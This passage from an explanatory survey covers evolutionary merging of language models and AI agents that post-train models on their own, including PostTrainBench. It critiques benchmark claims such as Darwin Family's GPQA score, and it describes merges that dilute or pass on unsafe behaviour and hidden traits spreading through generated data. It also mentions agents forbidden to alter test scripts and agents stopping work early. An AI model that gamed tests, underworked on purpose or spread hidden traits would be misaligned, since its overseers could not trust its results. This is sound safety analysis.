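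The method also worked on a model that answers questions about images. Merging Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA, an English vision model, raised the score on a Japanese test from 14.3 to 19.7. Here too, answers that weren't in Japanese normally scored zero.

People made most of the choices in these experiments. The researchers set the goal, picked the parents, wrote the scoring rule and published the winners. To test how much the choice of parents mattered, they added unrelated models, such as a German one and a biomedical one. A slightly modified version of the search scored 50.0% with the original three parents, 48.4% with four unrelated models added and 40.8% with eight. So a few bad parents do little harm, but someone still has to supply the good ones. Akiba and colleagues think evolution could also pick the parents from all public models. Labonne's AutoMerger, from around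 the same time, drew them at random from the top 20 of a leaderboard.

### Tools, costs and an alternative to evolution

Other people could soon run such searches without writing the code themselves. Akiba and colleagues note that two open-source packages, mergekit and Optuna Hub, adopted the method. In mergekit, the command is mergekit-evolve. The user writes a file that names the parents, the merging method and the tests, and the program runs CMA-ES on the coefficients. Mergenetic, a separate open-source library, lets users combine various merging methods and evolutionary algorithms, and can estimate a candidate's score from a small sample of questions.

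That last feature matters because scoring takes far more computation than merging. Averaging two sets of weights takes minutes, but the weight search above tested each of 1,000 merged models on 1,069 questions, which required more than a million written answers. The layer search ran for 100 rounds, each testing 128 candidates on 200 questions, for a total of about 2.6 million answers. The owner of the graphics processors pays to generate these answers, although this still costs far less than training a model from scratch.

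Bayesian optimisation is the obvious alternative when each trial takes so much computation. It fits a statistical model to all the recipes scored so far and uses it to predict an untried recipe's score and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tries a recipe that looks either promising or informative. CMA-ES keeps only a summary of earlier rounds, in the position and shape of its cloud. With six numbers to tune, Bayesian optimisation would probably need far fewer than 1,000 trials. It works less well with hundreds of numbers, as in the layer search, and is harder to spread over many processors because each choice depends on the results so far. Akiba and colleagues mainly compare their merges with unsearched merges and with fine-tuning. These comparisons are good evidence that searching helps, but they don't show that the search has to be evolutionary.

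### Darwin Family

VIDRAFT, a company in Seoul, makes the boldest claims for automatic merging so far. *Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of merged models and a search that starts from a diagnosis of the parent models. The "father" of the main example, Darwin-27B-Opus, is Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, and the "mother" is a Qwen model that another developer fine-tuned on reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

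A recipe in this system consists of 14 numbers, which the company calls a genome:

| Numbers | What they set |
|---|---|
| 1 | The overall balance between the parents |
| 3 | Separate balances for the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and the embeddings, which turn words into numbers |
| 2 | The share of its changes that each parent keeps |
| 6 | A balance for each of six blocks of layers, from bottom to top |
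| 1 | How far to trust the diagnosis |
| 1 | The mixture of two merging methods, DARE with TIES and SLERP |

The diagnosis, which the company calls an MRI, gives every tensor (a block of weights) in each parent an importance score. Half of the score comes from statistics of the weights themselves, such as their variance. The other half comes from running 123 sample prompts and measuring how differently the model responds inside to reasoning prompts and to everyday ones. The mother's suggested share of a tensor is her importance divided by the sum of both parents' importance. The final share is

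r = τ · r_MRI + (1 − τ) · r_genome

where τ is the trust number and r_genome is the share that the evolved balances would give. If the father's importance is 0.2 and the mother's is 0.6, the diagnosis suggests a share of 0.75 for the mother. If the genome suggests 0.35 and τ is 0.5, she gets 0.55.

This makes the process sound more like crossing two breeds than it is. If the mother is a fine-tune of the father, as her name suggests, then before any random dropping of changes each merged weight equals

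father + r × (mother − father)

so the search mostly decides how much of one round of fine-tuning to keep in each part of the network. That can still be worth doing, since fine-tuning often damages some skills while it improves others.

The search has two phases. In the first, CMA-ES runs for 20 rounds of 50 recipes and ranks them by a substitute score that takes little compute, without building any models. The second phase builds the most promising merges and tests them on what Kim and colleagues call "reasoning benchmarks". They don't name these benchmarks or describe any questions held back from the search. Their headline result is on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They report 86.9% for the merged model, 85.5% for the father and 86.2% for the mother. A simple average of the two parent models scored 86.1%. If GPQA Diamond was among the benchmarks that guided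 the search, the 86.9% partly reflects how well the recipe fits those 198 questions.

They also present evidence that the diagnosis helps. Setting τ to 0, so that only the genome counts, lowered the score to 84.4%. But they kept the other 13 numbers fixed, and the search had tuned those numbers to work with a τ of 0.556. A fair test would run a new search without the diagnosis.

Kim and colleagues also found that the evolved recipes kept the father's attention layers almost intact and took most of the feed-forward layers from the mother, a pattern they call an architectural regularity. But *Darwin-36B-Opus*, which VIDRAFT published on the Hub under the account name FINAL-Bench, describes a newer version of the engine that favours the mother in the attention layers. The pattern may depend on the parents.

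### What the 86.9% measures

Kim and colleagues write that they averaged all results over several runs with identical settings. The company's page for the model, FINAL-Bench's *Darwin-27B-Opus*, describes a different method for the same figure. The model first answered all 198 questions once and got 148 right (74.7%). The company then reran only the 50 questions the model had got wrong, eight more times each, and took the majority vote, with an extra round when the vote was close. This corrected 24 answers, raising the score to 172 out of 198 (86.9%).

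This procedure can only raise a score, because it retries every wrong answer and keeps every right one, including lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing on the 50 retried questions would have added 12 or 13 correct answers and brought the score to about 81%. The model did better than guessing, but the method only works on questions whose answers are already known, because otherwise nobody would know whether to retry.

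The father's score doesn't seem to include any such help. Qwen, the Alibaba team that made the father, lists its GPQA Diamond score as 85.5%. Kim and colleagues give the same figure, which suggests that they copied it. If so, they compared a father tested in the ordinary way with a child that got 50 second chances. It would be just as wrong to conclude that merging did harm because the child's 74.7% is lower than the father's 85.5%. FINAL-Bench limited first answers to 5,120 tokens on the 36B model and says that it tested all its "Opus" models identically, so the first pass may have cut off long chains of reasoning. Only a test of the parents and child under the same rules would show whether merging helped or harmed.

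The reported scores for the rest of the Darwin family also depend on retries or other extra work at answering time. Darwin-36B-Opus went from 73.2% to 88.4% on retries. FINAL-Bench's *Darwin-28B-Opus*, a merge of newer parents, got 148 questions right on its first pass, the same as Darwin-27B-Opus. Its higher final score of 88.9% comes entirely from the later stages, of which it had one more. VIDRAFT advertises 89.39% for *Darwin-28B-REASON* with a proprietary engine that does extra work at answering time, while the announcement of *Darwin-60B-DUO* lists Darwin-28B-REASON at 69.70% when it runs alone.

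Kim and colleagues also point to an official sixth place among 1,252 models on the GPQA Diamond leaderboard, but this is not an independent check. Such leaderboards automatically collect the scores that model owners store with their models, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub*. Hugging Face reserves its "verified" badge for tests run on its own computing service, according to its *Hub documentation*, and the page for Darwin-27B-Opus lists the model's 86.9% as self-reported. Epoch AI, a research institute, reruns GPQA Diamond to check leading developers' claims, but nobody outside VIDRAFT seems to have published a rerun of this model or of the search that produced it.

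### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Even if VIDRAFT had tested everything in the ordinary way, it would have been hard to tell whether the merge was better than its parents, because any program that tries many candidates and keeps the highest scorer tends to pick one whose score is partly luck.

A model that would get 86% of all possible questions of this kind right won't get exactly 86% on a particular 198. The standard error, which is the typical size of the miss, is

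√(0.86 × 0.14 / 198) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 points. Now imagine 100 merged models that are all exactly this good and whose errors are independent. Some will be lucky. The largest of 100 random draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the middle, so the winner will score about 92%, which is 6 points too high. The search will seem to have found a much better recipe when there was nothing to find.

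Merged models from the same parents don't have independent errors, however. They face the same questions and share most of their weights, so they tend to be lucky together. Luck that all candidates share can't help one of them beat another. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the winner's expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), which is one half when ρ is 0.75:

| Equally good candidates | Excess with independent errors (points) | Excess with correlation 0.75 (points) |
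|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

These figures use the bell-curve approximation, which makes the larger ones slightly too high. Even so, picking the best of ten closely related merges could by itself produce a larger gain than the 1.4 points Kim and colleagues report over the father model.

Real candidates differ in quality, so a winner usually comes first through both luck and merit. If the candidates' true scores vary about as much as the noise does, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. Searching is therefore worthwhile, but the winner should be expected to score lower when tested again.

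#### Comparing question by question

Shared luck also makes it easier to compare two models, provided one looks at individual questions. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Darwin's 86.9% is 172 right answers and the father's 85.5% is about 169, a difference of three. If the models disagreed on 13 questions and the child won eight of them, that would be an ordinary result for 13 coin tosses. The best case for the child is that they disagreed on just three questions and it won all three, but a fair coin comes up heads three times in a row one time in eight. So on this test, no pattern of answers behind those two totals could be convincing evidence that the child is better.

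#### Running the test again

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its score changes from one run to the next. Averaging many runs reduces this noise. Kim and colleagues report 30 runs for each version in their test of the trust number, with uncertainty of at most 0.4 points. But all 30 runs use the same 198 questions. If a recipe happens to suit those questions, its average will be precise but too high as an estimate of how the model would do on other questions.

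Scoring each candidate on only 20 questions cuts computation by nine tenths but raises the standard error of an 86% score from 2.5 percentage points to nearly 8. Libraries such as Mergenetic reduce this error by estimating the full-test score statistically, but the ranking will still be less precise than one from a full test.

#### Holding questions back

The reliable way to avoid an inflated score is to search on one set of questions and report the score on another. For their weight search, Akiba and colleagues used 1,069 English problems translated into Japanese and kept MGSM's 250 problems separate. They had first tried to search on problems from the original training set, but open mathematics models had already trained on those, so the scores were useless. The winner of 1,000 trials was very likely lucky on the 1,069 problems, but that luck can't have carried over to the 250, so 52.0%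 is a fair estimate for problems of this type.

A held-out test tends to overstate performance if researchers also use it to choose which model to report. In the layer search, the order of the two parents matters, so three parents can form six ordered pairs. Akiba and colleagues tried all the combinations and reported the best scores. If all six merges had been equally good, with independent errors, the best score would have been almost 4 points too high, compared with a reported gain over Abel of 6.4 points. The true inflation is probably smaller, because the pairs were not equally good, but it's another reason to put less weight on the layer search than on the weight search.

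Holding back half of GPQA Diamond wouldn't have helped VIDRAFT much, because a score on 99 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points. VIDRAFT would need about 5,000 questions to detect a true gain of 1.4 points with reasonable confidence (twice the standard error). Comparing the models question by question would reduce this to about 2,000 if their results differed on a tenth of the questions.

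## Experiments that breed populations of models over many generations

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches), a system from Sakana AI, the company that also developed Evolutionary Model Merge. Unlike the earlier method, M2N2 breeds from its own merges, so improvements can build up over generations.

### How M2N2 picks and merges parents

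M2N2 keeps an archive of models, which at first holds only the seed models that people supply. At each step the program picks two parents from the archive, merges them and tests the child. If the child does better than the worst model in the archive, it replaces that model.

To make the child, the program draws a random mixing ratio and a random point at which to split the list of weights. The parents swap shares at the split. Suppose parent A is (1, 1, 1, 1) and parent B is (5, 5, 5, 5), and the program draws a share of 0.25 for B and a split after the first weight. B then gets 0.25 before the split and 0.75 after it, so the child is (2, 4, 4, 4). A later merge might take this child's first three weights and A's last one, which gives (2, 4, 4, 1). M2N2 uses spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) instead of plain averages, but the principle is the same. Earlier searches needed a person to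 decide in advance which weights would share a coefficient, such as all those in one layer, whereas M2N2 evolves these boundaries too.

A population that breeds only from its top scorers soon consists of near-copies, and merging near-copies achieves very little. M2N2 counters this by making models share the credit for each question. The fitness of model i is

f(θᵢ) = Σⱼ cⱼ · s(xⱼ|θᵢ) / (zⱼ + ε), where zⱼ = Σₖ s(xⱼ|θₖ)

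Here s(xⱼ|θᵢ) is the model's score on question j, zⱼ is the total score of all models in the archive on that question, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The capacity cⱼ is the credit available for the question, which is 1 when answers are simply right or wrong. With three models and two questions, this might give:

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Ordinary score | Shared fitness |
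|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | wrong | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | right | wrong | 1 | 1/2 |
| C | wrong | right | 1 | 1 |

On an ordinary test, the three models tie. With shared fitness, C scores twice as high as A or B because no other model can answer question 2. If A and C produce a child that gets both questions right, three models share the credit for question 1 and two share the credit for question 2, so the child's fitness is 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6. C drops to 1/2, and A and B drop to 1/3, so A or B will probably be removed next.

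Other ways of keeping a population diverse require someone to choose which differences matter. MAP-Elites, for example, sorts models into a grid with chosen axes, such as accuracy on odd digits and accuracy on even digits, and keeps the best model in each cell. A very poor model can survive if no other model falls in its cell.

M2N2 also chooses mates. It draws the first parent according to shared fitness and the second according to how well it makes up for the first one's failures:

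g(A, B) = Σⱼ cⱼ/(zⱼ + ε) · max(s(xⱼ|B) − s(xⱼ|A), 0)

B's attraction counts only the questions on which B beats A, and gives more weight to those that few models can answer. In the table above, if A is the first parent, B's attraction is 0 and C's is 1, so A mates with C. If C is the first parent, A and B each have an attraction of 1/2.

### From handwritten digits to web shopping

Abrantes and colleagues first bred small networks, each with 19,210 weights, to recognise handwritten digits. The weights started out random, so the networks had no skills to combine until mutation, which added random noise to the weights, produced some. M2N2 clearly beat the other merging methods and roughly matched CMA-ES, which here adjusted every weight directly. Ten runs of M2N2 took about an hour, compared with 15 hours for CMA-ES.

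In this experiment, an ordinary genetic algorithm improved faster at first when it merged models than when it only mutated them, but it then stalled at a worse solution because its models had become too alike. M2N2 also stalled earlier and at worse solutions when the researchers weakened the competition for credit between its models.

They then merged WizardMath, which solves school mathematics problems, with AgentEvol, which carries out tasks on websites, including a simulated shop. Both language models descend from Llama 2 7B. Each method could test 1,000 candidates. The scores below come from separate test questions, and those for the merging methods are averages over three runs.

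| Model or method | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath (parent) | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol (parent) | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without mate choice | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without split point | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

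M2N2 has the best average, but its mathematics score is 34 points below WizardMath's. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, a summary for general readers, describes the merged model as excelling at both tasks, but it excels only at shopping. Keeping both parent models and sending each question to the right one would give an average of 81.6. That would take twice the memory and a way to sort the questions, but the 81.6 average shows how much skill the merge lost.

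Abrantes and colleagues call both mate choice and the split point crucial, but the split point looks more useful. In this experiment, removing it lowered the score by 2.3 points on average and by almost 6 in mathematics. Removing mate choice lowered the score by 0.45 points, which is less than the typical difference between runs. Mate choice helped more when they merged two networks that could each recognize half the digits.

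The 14-point lead over CMA-ES is weaker evidence for M2N2 than it seems. CMA-ES tuned one coefficient for each of 32 layers, and Abrantes and colleagues attribute its low score to these fixed boundaries. But M2N2 still scored 61.2 without the split point, when it had no boundaries. In that version, the descendants of two seed models differ in little more than one overall mixing ratio. CMA-ES could have produced much the same models by setting all 32 coefficients equal. CMA-ES therefore probably failed to find good settings within 1,000 trials, and a better-tuned run might have come much closer to M2N2's score.

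### Where new variation comes from

The language-model runs used no mutation because, according to Abrantes and colleagues, random changes don't work well on large models. There are far more ways to damage a network of seven billion weights than to improve it, and telling whether a change helped takes a whole round of testing. All the variation in these runs therefore came from the two seed models. If both seeds have about the same value for a particular weight, so will every descendant.

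In an earlier Sakana system, one kind of mutation did help. In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) started from three versions of Llama 3 8B that they had fine-tuned for coding, operating-system commands and database queries. CycleQD keeps one MAP-Elites grid per skill. In the coding grid, a model's scores on the other two skills determine its cell, and the best coder in each cell survives. The system breeds from the three grids in turn for 1,200 generations and considers every child for a place in all three. Because of this rotation, people don't have to decide how to weigh the skills against each other or how to mix the training data.

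CycleQD mutates a model by taking its changes from the base model, breaking each block of them into simple patterns with different strengths (a singular value decomposition), and randomly rescaling the strengths. If a block consists of two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5 would change them to 2 and 1.5. In a comparison of mutation methods, the average score was 49.4 without mutation, 48.5 with ordinary random noise and 51.7 with rescaling. The complete system reached 52.4, against 47.0 for one model fine-tuned on all the data. NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm for several goals at once, reached 51.6, so most of the gain over fine-tuning didn't need CycleQD's design. Rescaling only strengthens or weakens patterns that the models already have.

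Random noise can work when there are fewer weights to change. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, bred adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen base model. Their system, GENOME, starts with ten adapters for a two-billion-weight Gemma model, each trained in a different subject. It picks parents in proportion to their scores and mixes them in the same proportion, so parents that score 60% and 40% contribute 0.6 and 0.4 of the child. GENOME+, an extended version, also moves each model towards the best one and away from the worst, and combines the answers of the top three.

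To adapt the population to a new task, a person supplied only 200 questions with answers. GENOME+ then ran for ten generations, which took between half an hour and two hours on a single consumer graphics card. On DROP, a test of reasoning about a text, the score rose from 30.4 for the best starting model to 47.1. Much of that gain came from combining three models' answers; without this step, the score was 37.0. Removing mutation lowered scores by 3 to 7%, while replacing selection with random choice lowered them by 12 to 18%.

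GENOME+ improved much more on questions that need reasoning (24%) than on questions that need knowledge (6%), as one would expect if breeding makes better use of what the parents learned but can't supply facts that none of them learned. A better search method doesn't remove this limit. *EvoGM* (2026), for example, trains a second network on winning and losing candidates to propose mixing coefficients, but the coefficients still combine existing changes. Breeding can't keep improving models indefinitely unless something also trains them, which AI agents have begun to do.

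### Training between merges

In Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, a biologist combines breeding with training. He ran three lineages of adapters on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. In each of six generations, every lineage learned one new skill from 300 examples, such as answering science questions, and reviewed 150 examples of earlier skills. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders. He then compared several rules for merging, with three runs each:

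| Rule | Final accuracy on all six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the child beats the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge with an ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

The lineages that always merged reached 0.65 before they collapsed. Optional merging gave an early lead, 0.68 against 0.60, because a partner could pass on skills that a lineage hadn't learned yet. The lead disappeared as every lineage worked through the whole syllabus. Lineages rejected 44% of the proposed merges in the first generation and all of them by the sixth.

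Training therefore produced the lasting progress in this experiment, while merging gave only a head start. This is partly because the experiment was designed so that every lineage would eventually learn every skill. Merging might help more in a population whose members always learn different skills.

The experiment is also relevant to a hypothesis that Abrantes and colleagues proposed but didn't test. They suspect that models which evolve together are under strong pressure to remain mergeable. A model that drifted too far from the others would have no viable offspring, so it would stop improving and die out.

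In Gilestro's experiments, merges failed when the parents had learned conflicting conventions, meaning different ways of answering the same kind of question. For example, one parent sorted lists in ascending order and the other in descending order when the question didn't specify which. When he trained the parents entirely on such conflicts, the merged models scored between 0.02 and 0.16 on the disputed questions, below the 0.23 to 0.25 of either parent. His results suggest that drifting apart does not make models incompatible. When he trained adapters on separate tasks for twelve passes through the data instead of one, their merges improved from 0.76 to 0.95 on the parents' own tasks.

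The lineages that always merged collapsed at about the same time even when Gilestro moved the conflicting skills to the beginning or end of the syllabus, so conflicting conventions don't fully explain the collapse. Something else that builds up over the generations must contribute, perhaps the age of the adapters or the number of skills in them.

If Abrantes and colleagues are right, selection would probably favor models that keep shared conventions, but only where models must merge to reproduce. In Gilestro's experiment, where merging was optional, the models eventually stopped merging and did just as well, because training let them continue without it. A model on the Hub can likewise have many fine-tuned descendants without ever being merged.

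Gilestro's results also point to a possible weakness in how M2N2 pairs parents. Across 39 pairs, the more often the two parents gave different answers to the same questions, the more accuracy the merge lost (a rank correlation of 0.45). The distance between their weights did not predict the loss. M2N2 looks for a partner that succeeds where the first parent fails, so the parents it pairs will disagree on those questions. Disagreement ought to be harmless if one parent simply doesn't know the answer, but when he tried to exclude such cases by counting only confident answers, the measure predicted the losses no better.

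### Software that invents the tasks

In all these systems, people chose the tests. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) gave much of this work to software in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*. Their system, AC/DC, also from Sakana AI, breeds models and tasks together for 50 generations. It keeps 16 models and 250 active tasks, and makes eight new models per generation.

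Every five generations, a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes new tasks together with the code that marks the answers. It makes an existing task harder or easier, or writes a new variant of it, depending on how many of the current models pass. It then tries to solve the new task and corrects errors in the marking code. A judge model rejects tasks that are too similar to old ones, and the program drops any that no model can solve. Three expert reviewers looked at 47 of the resulting tasks and rated 98% as correct and 69% as unlike standard benchmarks.

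Dai and colleagues measure success mainly by coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group gets right. Eight evolved models based on Qwen2.5 7B covered 9.8 percentage points more than the 72-billion-weight model, but they had eight tries at each question while the large model had one. One ordinary 7B model asked eight times covered only 0.6 points less than the evolved group. When a selection procedure picked one of the eight answers, the evolved group scored 1.1 points below the large model. Across four model families, the evolved groups covered an average of 2 points more than an ordinary model asked repeatedly, so the breeding seems to have produced a little useful diversity.

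People still supplied the seed models, the first tasks, the task-writing model and the filters. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the seed models limit what the population can learn. They also suggest that evolved models could in future replace the task-writing model, which never changes.

Such a loop would need an outside check on its answers. Gilestro simulated 60 agents that scored each other partly on the truth and partly on agreement. When only agreement counted, they settled confidently on a wrong answer. He notes that the set-up leads to this result, since a rule that rewards agreement will produce it. Models that wrote and marked their own tests could end up being scored by much the same rule.

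### What models inherit without being scored

Song and Zheng point out that all search-based merging depends on the quality of the fitness function. But a merge also passes on traits that the fitness function doesn't measure.

Abrantes and colleagues used M2N2 to merge four image generators, one specialised in Japanese prompts and the other three mainly in English. They scored the children only on Japanese captions, yet the final model also understood English. The researchers generated images from 100 Japanese captions and from their English translations, then measured how similar the two images in each pair were. The merged model averaged 0.79, the Japanese parent 0.70 and the others less than 0.59. Some of this English ability may not have come from breeding, because the researchers gave every child the Japanese parent's text encoder, the part that reads the prompt, and that parent already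 handled some English.

CycleQD selected models for computing skills, but its final model also kept most of the abilities that selection didn't score. It retained 95% of the base model's score on a set of reasoning tests, while the coding parent retained only 57%. In school mathematics it retained only 88%, about the average of its three parents, so selection had not reduced the loss there.

Test conditions can also favour a trait that nobody meant to select. AC/DC cut off answers after 512 tokens during breeding, so long-winded models tended to fail. Dai and colleagues found that the evolved models had become more concise, which helped them on benchmarks that also limited length. But the same pressure could remove warnings or explanations that the marking code doesn't reward.

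Safety behaviour is at risk for similar reasons. Suppose one parent refuses dangerous requests and the other answers them. These are conflicting conventions in Gilestro's sense, so the child can't keep both. If only the first parent has the relevant change in its weights, an equal merge halves that change, and two more merges with models that lack it leave an eighth. The behaviour may not fade at the same rate, but a fitness function that tests only mathematics won't protect it. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that popular merging methods can pass on a parent's unsafe behaviour along with its skills. They reduced the problem by including safety examples in the data that guided the merge, so somebody had to decide to score safety.

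Models can also inherit traits through data, when one model learns from text or images that another has generated. Rare abilities easily disappear this way. Gilestro trained a series of image generators, each only on digits generated by the previous one, and within fifteen generations only one of the thirty kinds of digit remained. Adding about 10% real images in each generation preserved all thirty. In his mathematical model, the number of real examples matters more than their share. If a behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 real examples, it has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a generation that receives 10,000 fresh real examples.

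Generated data can carry hidden traits as well. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the training data never mentioned animals. Harmful tendencies were passed on in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models, but members of a breeding population usually share a base, because merging requires it. If they also train on each other's output, a trait could spread among them without appearing in any merge recipe, and people who read the training data would not find it.

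## Experiments in which AI agents train models on their own

AI agents can now do the training that a breeding loop needs to keep improving its models. An agent finds training data, writes and runs the training program, reads the score and decides what to try next, without a person approving any step.

### The set-up of PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can do post-training on their own. Post-training is the stage that turns a base model, which can only continue a text, into an assistant that follows instructions. In each job, the agent is given one of four base models and has to raise its score on one of seven benchmarks as high as it can. The base models are Alibaba's Qwen3 in two sizes, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and Google's Gemma 3. They have 1.7 to 4 billion weights each.

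The agent gets ten hours on one H100 graphics processor and unrestricted access to the web, but no starter code, training data or suggested method. It can run the benchmark on its current model and check the remaining time at any point. Its instructions forbid it to ask the user for feedback, train on the benchmark's test questions, change the test script or start from any model other than the one provided.

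Pairing four models with seven benchmarks gives 28 jobs. Rank and colleagues ran most of the leading agents on every job three times, for 84 runs per agent, and ran the others once per job.

An agent in this test is a language model plus its scaffold, the software that carries out the model's commands and shows it the results. The scaffold can greatly affect the score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, but only 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode, barely more than the models score without training.

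The agent chooses which variants to build and which to keep, two of the seven choices in a breeding loop. People choose the objective and the scoring, and they pay for the computing. The test does not include publication or adoption, because nobody has to use the finished models.

### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues give a condensed log of Claude Opus 4.5 training Gemma 3 for HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model completes short Python functions from a description.

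The agent first listed seven tasks, checked the timer and the processor, and tested the untrained model on 20 problems, all of which it got wrong. The agent then searched the web for a dataset of programming exercises and wrote a program to fine-tune the model on it with LoRA, a common way of training adapters. The program filtered out exercises containing function names from the test so that the model wouldn't train on the answers.

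The agent's first training run was far too long for the ten hours allowed for the whole job. The agent had asked for two passes through about 203,000 examples. After five hours and 43 minutes, the run was 38% complete with an estimated nine hours left, and then the command timed out. An engineer who had checked the speed after a few minutes would have seen that the run needed almost 15 hours.

With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and this time training finished. But the test script could not load the model because a file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also handles images and needs a settings file for them. It downloaded the file, and the model scored 28.7% on 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained again, with two passes through 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%. It submitted that model after 104 turns and 9 hours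 20 minutes.

In effect, the agent started three variants, finished two, and kept the better one. That is far fewer than the 1,000 recipes that Akiba and colleagues tried. But CMA-ES learns only which recipes scored better, whereas an agent can read an error message and fix the cause. The agent therefore learns more from each attempt, which it needs to do because it has time for so few in ten hours.

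### What a run costs

The traced job cost $4.62 in API fees, which an AI company charges for the use of its model. Rank and colleagues also list much larger fees "per run", at about $420 for the same agent, $600 to $750 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about $910 for Qwen3 Max.

The larger figures are most likely totals for all 28 jobs. Dividing $420 by 28 gives an average of $15 a job, which is plausible if the traced job cost $4.62. If $420 were the price of a single job, the traced job would have been about 90 times cheaper than usual.

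On this reading, Opus 4.6 cost between $21 and $27 a job in fees. Renting an H100 costs $2.50 to $3 an hour, or up to $30 for the full ten hours, so one job costs less than $60 and all 28 cost about $1,600 at most. Several other agents, including GPT-5.2, cost less than $35 in fees for all 28 jobs, so processor rental made up nearly all of their cost. Many hobbyists could afford a single job at these prices, although a person still has to decide to pay for it.

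### Where the points come from

Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and the versions their own developers had post-trained averaged 51.1%. Rank and colleagues also tested the untrained models with a few solved examples before each question, a technique called few-shot prompting. This raised the average to 18.1% without any training.

| Benchmark (score in %) | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' versions |
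|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
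| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The untrained models scored low partly because they failed to answer in the right format. On GPQA they got 8.5%, while random guessing would get 25%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to raise the overall score to about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

The average is weighted. The weight of benchmark i is proportional to

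1 / (developers' scoreᵢ − untrained scoreᵢ)

so a benchmark counts for more if official post-training improved it less. The effect is that closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same amount to the average, about 6.2 points.

Function calling accounts for about 5.6 of the 15.7 points by which the agent, Opus 4.6, improved on the untrained models, and for its entire lead over few-shot prompting. On the other six benchmarks combined, ten hours of training did slightly worse than showing the untrained model some examples. The comparison is imperfect because the few-shot tests also left out the template that normally marks up a conversation for the model. But it suggests that in March 2026 the best agent had mostly taught the models function calling and some formatting.

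#### Why function calling is different

In function calling, a model reads a request and the description of a function, and must write a command that a program can run. If someone asks for the weather in Oslo in Celsius, the right answer might be get_weather(city="Oslo", unit="celsius"). A base model may understand the request but answer in prose, which scores zero. Many public datasets show the required format, and fine-tuning on them is quick.

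An agent's model also only has to do well on the task being tested. Google's version of Gemma 3 has to chat, translate, write code and refuse dangerous requests, while an agent's version can lose any of those abilities that the test doesn't measure without lowering its score. That helps explain how GPT-5.1 Codex Max got Gemma 3 to 89% on function calling, while Google's version scored 67%. An agent also beat Hugging Face's version of SmolLM3 by 91% to 84%, although Hugging Face had trained that model for tool use.

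Rank and colleagues list a third win, for Gemma 3 on GPQA, by 33% to 31%. That margin could easily be luck, because a score near 32% on a 448-question test has a standard error of about 2 points.

Learning a format can't fix a model's weaknesses in competition mathematics and creative writing. Official post-training can take thousands of processor hours, compared with the agents' ten, and it often includes methods that the agents rarely tried. Every agent mainly used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The only kind of reinforcement learning in the runs was GRPO, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the correct attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO in a third of its jobs, Opus 4.6 used it in 3%, and agents built on other companies' models never used it. The agents spent most of their effort on new versions of the same program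 with different data or settings, producing up to ten versions in a single job.

The agents also tended to stop early. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours, and when Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour. The leaderboard on the PostTrainBench website has separate entries for "reprompted" agents, which a person told to continue each time they stopped.

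### Agents that broke the rules

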